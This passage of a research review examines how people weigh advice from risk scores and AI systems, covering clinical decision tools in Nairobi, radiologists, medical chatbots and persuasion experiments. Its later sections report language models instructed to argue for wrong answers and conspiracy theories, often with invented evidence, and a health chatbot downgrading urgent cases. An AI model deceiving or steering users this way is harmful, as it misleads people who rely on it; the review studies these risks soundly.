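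Killings are also rare compared with reports. AlgorithmWatch counted 600,000 cases by January 2020. Even including all 247 deaths, some of which happened later, that is about one death for every 2,400 cases. At that rate, any system that gives close protection to a small group will miss many of the eventual victims. VioGén's main task is to predict repeat attacks, which are much more common and may have different warning signs.

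Police protection also makes the system look worse than it is. If a woman gets a high score, the police guard her, which may save her life. If it does, she is not counted among the dead, even though the system was right about her. Women with low scores therefore make up a larger share of the deaths. Bail has a similar problem, because detention hides what a person would have done. To correct for the effect of protection, an auditor would need the ministry's records to find women who gave similar answers but received different levels of protection.

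None of this excuses an individual mistake. A death after a low score shows that the system and the officer together missed a woman in danger, and her file may show whether the officer had a reason to raise the score. If many files contain such reasons, that would be strong evidence of automation bias. But the deaths can't show how many more or fewer women would have died if officers had trusted their own judgement.

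The Star, however, reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall, and AlgorithmWatch calls its performance reasonable and says that hardly anyone thinks things would be better without it. But The Markup notes that much of the favourable research comes from people who work on the tool with the government. Gemma Galdon, who heads Eticas, told The Markup that without independent audits the ministry cannot confidently call the death of a woman with a low score an exception. Without those audits, critics can't confidently call such a death typical either.

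### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

Researchers can rarely study what officials do when a score is plainly wrong, because usually nobody knows which scores are wrong. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County is an exception, because a technical fault distorted some scores and researchers could later recalculate them. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the scoring tool in August 2016.

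Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, probably because they lacked the resources for more, but they chose different ones. When the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was very high, the system labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Among calls whose correct score was high enough for that label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

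Despite the label's name, staff investigated only 66% of the calls that carried it. When the label was there by mistake, they investigated 57%, only modestly fewer. The label did not cause all of the investigations into mislabeled calls, since staff investigated nearly half of all calls.

Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls showing a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label about as often when the screen showed a far lower score as when it showed the right one. The visits that followed mostly supported their decisions. In the same 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

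Staff could notice the errors mostly because they had access to the facts behind the score. The fault made the live system read some entries in a family's history as zero, but staff could open the same records and see the correct history. They had also heard the caller. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a file without a score. The tool showed only a number, without reasons, which may also have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that a neat summary of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded staff not to open the records.

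These advantages are easy to lose. A Spanish officer with little training in domestic violence has less reason to doubt a low score, and so does a bail judge who never speaks to the defendant before deciding. Allegheny County may face a similar problem as its staff turn over, because De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether people who had only worked with the score would have caught the same mistakes.

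## Clinicians and patients who receive AI medical advice

The call screeners in Allegheny County caught wrong scores because they knew the underlying facts. Clinicians usually do too, because they have examined the patient before they receive any advice. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms also have the facts, but often don't know which ones matter. Both groups now take advice from systems that score very well on medical exams, but patients don't benefit from much of that ability.

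### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice instead of a medical degree. In 2025 Penda gave half of these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work. One user, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits the tool, and told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed the defect on any other day.

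*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks clinicians' notes as they write them. Whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes so far to a model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but they don't have to change anything. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

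From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the tool. For the other half, the software recorded the model's alerts without showing them, so Penda could see how often clinicians fixed a problem without being alerted to it.

Staff tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last rating of some part of the visit was red. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts had almost no persuasive effect. This was worrying because Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them mostly good.

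Some of the causes were mundane. When many clinicians used the system at once, its answers came late. Some clinicians wrote up a visit after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when it was awkward to call the patient back and change the plan. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and staff rewrote the prompt so that the tool stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't offer. Managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, and a colleague at each clinic showed the others how to use the tool well. Clinicians also learned their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers', and many were surprised by their rank.

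The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. Some of this gap came from learning. The share of visits that drew a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and stayed at 45–50% in the other. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts got worse again towards the end, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention to the tool altogether.

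The left-in-red rate measures how often clinicians leave a red alert unresolved, whether or not the alert is right. Giving in to a mistaken alert therefore improves a clinician's score as much as correcting a real error. One clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections in red even after they had noted that the patient was vomiting everything up. Pushing clinicians to follow the tool makes sense only if its alerts are good, and most of them seem to have been. Independent doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where treatment was left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. However, the colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests.

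### Fewer errors, and patients who felt the same

To measure the effect on care, 108 doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, when Penda began its push, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. In February the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. The model was the same in both periods, so the larger gain probably came from clinicians acting on the advice more often, though the engineers were still improving the software in February.

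The doctors judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Doctors who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it.

Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About six in ten patients didn't answer the call.

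Penda's safety reports include two deaths, one in each group, where the model had raised red alerts. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who couldn't see the alerts. An infant with low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool, but the pop-ups didn't always appear in the first weeks, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case where the tool's advice caused harm.

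A more rigorous test of AI Consult's effect on patients' health began four days after this study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at Penda to work with or without the tool, which still ran on GPT-4o, and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or came to harm, for instance through a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

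After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could also be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it provides stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

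The study's panel of Kenyan family doctors did find better care in the records, where the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28% of cases. Since most of the alerts were sound, following them too little was probably a bigger problem than following them too much.

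This time Penda added no incentives to follow the advice, which may partly explain the weak result. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably also used the tool in the earlier study and kept what they learned. Most people with an ordinary infection recover within two weeks regardless of what the clinician writes down.

Patients' judgments of their care can even be misleading. In the earlier study, people who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they hoped for. A tool that persuades a clinician not to prescribe a needless antibiotic may therefore help patients without their noticing. In the randomised trial, antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient in the group with the tool,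 while the model cost 4 cents to run.

Penda had reason to want good alerts, and nobody paid for a particular drug to appear in them. That isn't true of every alert system, since an opioid maker once paid for alerts in American medical records.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

At Penda, the advice helped once people acted on it. Radiologists in an American-led experiment also acted on advice, from a model more accurate than most of them, but on average their readings did not improve. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Some readings came with predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 image-reading model, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both or neither. The radiologists gave the probability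 of each finding and said whether it needed follow-up. The researchers scored them against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI model CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its predictions. When they saw those predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the model's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the model didn't have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists'.

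The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when the model predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and did harm when its confidence was low. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were already confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

Someone who combines information correctly can't do worse on average by getting more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues compared readings of the same X-rays by the same people with and without the predictions, and the explanation that fitted best involved two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's prediction much too little weight. They also treated it as independent of what they had already seen, although they and the model had looked at the same picture. Written in odds, their behaviour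 was roughly

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the model's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the model's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. A perfect reasoner would have 1 for both exponents and would count only what the prediction added to their own reading, but the radiologists counted the whole prediction, including what they already knew from that reading.

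Suppose that one patient in five has a condition, which makes the odds 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in people with the condition, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The model has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so it also reports 50%. Its report adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. But if they treat the report as independent evidence, they count the shadow twice, and the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. The real radiologists discounted the model heavily, so their odds would rise by a factor of only 4^0.26, or about 1.4, to a probability of 59%. If they order follow-up whenever the probability is above 55%, this patient gets a test that the evidence doesn't justify.

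Suppose the radiologist also gives another patient a 50% chance of having the condition, but the model detects a feature the radiologist missed, one that is nine times as common in people without the condition. The correct probability is then 10%. A radiologist who gives this evidence an exponent of 0.26 lowers the estimate only to about 36%.

So the same habit makes people adjust their estimates too much when the model's advice repeats information they already have, and too little when it adds new information. Double counting can make the advice harmful, but underweighting alone wouldn't, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still gains. Telling the radiologists to trust the model more would therefore improve their estimate for the second patient but worsen it for the first, by raising it from 59% towards 80%.

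Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do better to give most cases either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, made a similar case in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol. RSNA (2025), the society of radiologists that published the editorial, summarised it as a call for a clear separation of roles. The argument depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining the model's predictions with their own judgement being hard to correct. If radiologists learned to combine the two properly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the predictions.

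The results may differ from Penda's because the advice was presented differently. The radiologists saw a probability for every case, including the middling probabilities that misled them, and a number alone doesn't show which part of the image it is based on. AI Consult interrupts only when the model detects a serious problem, and it gives a reason that the clinician can check while the patient is in the room. Penda's clinicians also had more room to improve, since doctors found treatment errors in more than half of their visits without AI Consult. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

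### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

Chatbots give reasons and doctors can ask them questions, but that hasn't been enough for doctors to benefit fully from what chatbots can do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a GPT-4-era trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors given a chatbot for difficult diagnoses did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the chatbot alone.

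A later trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors would follow wrong AI advice. It gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

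Doctors who received sound AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The gap was 18 points for the share of cases in which the doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right. These figures are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, reasoning scores on the other three fell by about 28 points.

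The doctors showed automation bias even though their training should have protected them from it. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Errors were also far more common in the trial than they would be in practice, so it measures how much damage a wrong answer does but not how often GPT-4o gives one.

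*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up with a newer model, tested a way to make doctors more selective about which AI advice they follow. The 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured light showing how highly three other models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice.

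The light gave doctors a reason to doubt particular pieces of advice, which a general warning can't do. But the test favored the light, because the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers and the other models had no particular reason to share them. If several models made the same mistake, as they might if they learned from similar texts, the light would show green.

### Where patients lose the advice

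Doctors know what a useful description of an illness looks like. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people lack that knowledge. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios to imagine happening at home. Participants named the conditions they were considering and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

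When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without a chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups did about equally badly at deciding what to do next, with fewer than half of the participants choosing correctly. The models alone got this right in only 56.3% of cases, so the people using them had less good advice to draw on.

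The transcripts show where the relevant conditions went missing.

| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole scenario | 95% |
| Somewhere in the conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The models never gave people roughly a quarter of the advice they could have given. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the signs of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a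 dark room.

The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, people included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half the time that one came up. They had little help in choosing, since the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were right, which is barely better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random and close to following its advice blindly.

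Participants had no real symptoms, and someone in pain may describe it more fully than someone reading about it. Real patients also have more to lose from a bad decision. Still, the findings suggest that exam questions, a common test of medical chatbots, are a poor guide to how well people do with a chatbot's help. The models usually passed such questions on the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while the people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with other language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

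A doctor asks questions to get the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, a doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the one doctors finally accepted. A chatbot that only answers people's questions doesn't ask for the information it lacks, even if it has extensive medical knowledge.

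Newer products may still give bad advice. The same paper cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the system told more than half of the people with emergencies to seek care within a day or two instead of going to hospital. In borderline cases, its advice changed much more often when the patient mentioned that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A person given such advice might be safer ignoring it, so a more persuasive chatbot would do more harm.

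### How general the pattern is

Radiologists, doctors and members of the public all did worse with AI advice than the AI did alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, on medicine and many other subjects. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they did better than either alone when the person was the better judge, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was. They also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

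If people followed the advice blindly, much of the same pattern would appear. The meta-analysis gives a reason to ask whether a person should decide at all when the system is clearly better. In medicine, that question also involves liability and consent, which accuracy can't settle. The meta-analysis gives no reason to withhold advice from someone who would otherwise decide alone.

People may resist AI advice more when they have to give their own answer first. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Researchers like this order because it shows who changed their mind, but people in Berger and colleagues' data seemed to cling to their first answers. AI Consult may have the same effect, since it comments on what the clinician has just written.

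Many experiments also end before people can learn how good their adviser is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of its findings, while others rejected almost none. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients were no more likely to die.

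Those radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Agreement would rise in either case, and deaths are too imprecise a measure to show which happened, because survival depends on much more than one scan. To find out, researchers would need to know which of the flagged clots were real and whether the radiologists still rejected the false ones.

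In the chest X-ray experiment, neither experience nor skill reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI's predictions. Radiologists with a more accurate idea of how often they were right gained more, according to a 2026 analysis by Martin that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Self-knowledge seems to help because a doctor who knows which of their own judgements are unreliable has some idea of when to follow the AI.

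At Penda, clinicians made fewer mistakes even before the tool commented. Korom and colleagues estimate that this avoided one important treatment error at the first attempt for every seven to ten patients. Adoption rates don't capture this benefit, because a clinician who has learned to avoid an error gets no alert to follow. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on a tool for years may lose skills they would need to catch its errors.

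### What newer models change

Almost all of these results come from older models. CheXpert dates from 2019. GPT-4o, which advised the clinicians in Nairobi, the doctors in Pakistan and many of the participants in Britain, dates from 2024. Newer models give better advice, but it improves decisions only to the extent that people use it.

Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and gets advice from a system that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. If they respond as people did in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, adopting 34% of the advice that would correct an error and 20% of the advice that would cause one, they would be right in about 75% of cases. If the system were right 95% of the time and their habits stayed the same, they would be right in 79%. Their accuracy would rise by less than four points, while someone who always followed the system would gain the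 full 15 points of its improvement.

People may change their habits as they notice that a system has improved, and the evidence from the hospital radiologists suggests that they do, though slowly. But a more accurate system also gives people less practice at spotting its mistakes. The doctors in Pakistan knew that chatbots err, and many still missed errors when half of their cases contained them. If only one case in fifty contained an error, fewer patients would be harmed, but each error would probably be harder to catch.

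## The same AI adviser giving honest and dishonest advice

Most of the bad advice in the medical studies came from a system's weaknesses. But a chatbot can also have the right answer and argue fluently for the wrong one because someone instructed it to. People may follow its good advice more readily than its bad advice, because a false position is harder to defend without contradictions and a listener may notice the weak spots. If that protection were strong, a sponsor could do only limited harm even with a very persuasive chatbot.

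### A quiz with a persuader

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tested this with 1,242 Americans. Some took a ten-question quiz alone. Others discussed each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to push for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

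Each question had two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia, and some paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" had no written language. The persuaders knew the correct answers to both kinds, so their bad advice on these questions didn't come from ignorance. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, for which the persuaders saw only the recent trend.

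| Who the quiz taker talked to | Right answers when the persuader pushed for the right one | Right answers when the persuader pushed for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and dishonest advice lowered it by 15.1. Honest advice from human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points, and dishonest advice lowered it by the same amount. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for roughly eight points more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a human.

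A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when honest and lowered it by 17.5 points when dishonest. On the kinds of question that both studies used, quiz takers chose DeepSeek's answer 92% of the time when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. The rates for human persuaders were 90% and 28%, and only the difference for wrong answers was statistically significant. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the humans had worked with a different group of quiz takers.

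People taking the quiz alone already chose the right answer 70–75% of the time, which explains part of the gap between the adoption rates for honest advice (92%) and dishonest advice (35%).

It is more informative to compare how many answers each kind of advice changed with how many it could have changed. Out of 100 questions, someone working alone gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. Honest advice from Claude could improve only the 30 wrong answers, and it corrected about 12 of them, or 41%. Dishonest advice could spoil any of the 70 right answers, and it spoiled about 15, or 22%. These figures are rough because they assume that nobody moved away from the advice, but they are close to Berger and colleagues' 34% and 20%. By this measure, people did tell good advice from bad, though not well enough to protect them. By the break-even formula for steering, quiz takers would have done better alone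 if Claude had misled them on more than about 45% of the questions, or DeepSeek on more than about 32%.

### Who resists a false argument

Some of the resistance in the quiz surely came from people who already knew the answers. Someone who knows that Orwell wrote *1984* doesn't need advice and can ignore a chatbot that says otherwise. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions about physics, probability and logic, which students answered correctly only about half the time. After answering alone, participants discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, that argued for an assigned answer.

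To separate the effect of an argument's truth from that of the chatbot's reputation, the researchers pooled conversations in which participants couldn't tell from its record whether it was right this time. When the chatbot disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them in 81% of cases when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

Nearly all of that ten-point gap came from people who were confident in their first answer. In the fitted model, the advantage of true arguments was about one point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Confidence mainly protected people who were already right. As it rose from 50% to 90%, the chance that the chatbot would talk someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance that it would correct someone who was wrong fell only from 83% to 77%.

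This gives the truth an advantage, but it does little to help people seeking advice, who usually ask because they aren't sure. Confidence was also a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Argument does seem to expose some falsehoods. When participants saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer, true messages were no more persuasive than false ones. Truth had an advantage only in conversation, and the advantage was clearest when the adviser was another person. Human advisers persuaded 65% of those who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The human advisers did worst when arguing for a false answer they had rejected at the start, which suggests that people find it hard to lie well.

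Models may once have had a similar handicap. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up a false position mid-conversation and conceded that the participant was right. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. Part of the truth's apparent advantage may therefore have come from older models failing to follow instructions, and newer models follow them better.

### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. The decline came from its dishonest advice, which lost about 1.6 points per question, while its honest advice showed no clear loss. DeepSeek's lead shrank similarly. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it were harder to persuade afterwards, complying 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Staying that sure while a human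 persuader argued against a right answer made almost no difference to later compliance.

The quiz takers didn't learn the correct answers until the end, so they must have judged Claude by what they already knew. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback did not learn to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong. Their participants discussed four questions with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong, and then a fifth on which they were unsure. Without feedback, the chatbot that had been wrong persuaded them on the fifth question 89% of the time, and the one that had been right 90% of the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the rates were 61% and 95%, so most were still persuaded by a chatbot they had seen get four questions wrong.

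The difference may be because the quiz was easier and had twice as many rounds, which gave the quiz participants more chances to catch a lie, but nobody has tested this directly. Jones and colleagues' participants resisted false claims more than true ones in the early rounds, but without feedback this didn't make them more wary of the adviser later.

Even participants who saw the correct answers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had made an honest mistake or had been deliberately instructed to give wrong answers. They rated the two explanations as almost equally likely. Users can therefore mistake a deployer's attempt to steer them for an ordinary error.

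### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports four experiments on beliefs that people may care about more than quiz answers. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading the participant.

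The first two experiments used GPT-4o, once with its safety training largely removed and once in its ordinary form. Both versions were allowed to invent evidence, and both moved belief about as far in one direction as in the other. The fourth experiment also allowed four of the most capable models at the time to invent evidence. The table shows three of those models, along with GPT-4o from the third experiment, where it was told to use only accurate arguments.

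| Model | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 points | 23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 points | 16.1 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 points | 20.9 points | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 5.9% |

When the models were allowed to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. Of the three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but outright lying clearly didn't determine how persuasive they were.

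Misleading people also seems to have done little or no damage to the chatbots' ratings or to trust in AI, though the direction of any effect is unclear. Costello and colleagues report that participants found a chatbot more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and trusted AI more afterwards. But one sentence about the pooled data reports the opposite for both the ratings and trust, with a difference in trust of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Both honest and misleading advice moved people more if they trusted AI more at the outset.

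A likely reason for this symmetry is that people can't check facts during a conversation. The chatbots typically made 10 to 20 checkable claims for their side, while participants sent only four or five messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compares chatbots with skilled human persuaders, found that the number of checkable claims predicted how far a conversation moved people, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often, which was associated with higher compliance. A chatbot can write just as much and sound just as certain when it argues for a false answer.

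In an older experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, explained why each was true or false. Participants found GPT-3's deceptive explanations more convincing than its honest ones.

### What limited the damage

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, without reducing its ability to argue against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations.

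When the accurate GPT-4o did argue for a theory, it still had about 64% of the effect of the ordinary version. It chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would have weakened them. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation may find nothing false. The same would be true of a shopping assistant that mentions only the real strengths of a sponsor's product.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly didn't promote conspiracy theories. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to argue for it, and declined outright in another 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points in that group. Capable models can behave this way, but the results for the other three show that they don't do so by default.

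Corrections also worked. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read that it might have used false information. They then immediately talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Most came to believe the theory less than they had at the start. But outside a study, people misled by a chatbot will rarely get an immediate correction or one based on the full transcript.

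### Where the truth did better

Arguing against a theory produced more very large changes of belief, such as 40 points or more, than arguing for one. Because the average effects were similar, the rest of the participants who heard the case against a theory probably moved less than those who heard the case for one. An honest chatbot may therefore be more likely to change someone's mind completely, but no more likely to change it slightly.

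The clearest difference was in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, each raised the share who would publish a supporting post by less than nine points, and neither increase was clearly more than chance. The difference appeared even among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the chatbot's position.

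Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might be false, partly because sharing them can damage their reputation. If so, people may be holding back more to avoid embarrassment than because they care whether a claim is true. Supporting a conspiracy theory in public carries a stigma that repeating a false claim about a mattress or a vitamin does not, so the result may not extend to ordinary bad advice. The posts were also hypothetical, and people may be less careful with real ones.

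### Why a measure of persuasiveness needs a direction

Many tests of persuasive AI measure how far a system moves people towards an assigned position. Averaging the results over true and false positions shows how persuasive the system is, but not whether it is more persuasive when arguing for the truth. A system that moves people 15 points towards the truth and 15 points towards falsehoods gets the same average as one that moves them 28 points towards the truth and 2 towards falsehoods, although the second is far safer to use.

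Maximising such an average could lead a developer to remove a safeguard, because the accuracy instruction lowers GPT-4o's score by weakening its case for conspiracy theories. Testing only honest persuasion would show little difference between the versions, since GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories about equally well with its safety training largely removed, in its ordinary form and with the accuracy instruction. To find out which version is safe for people to use, researchers need to measure persuasion in both directions and report the results separately, alongside what people would have believed or chosen without the advice.

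## Personal advice from a chatbot and its effect on well-being

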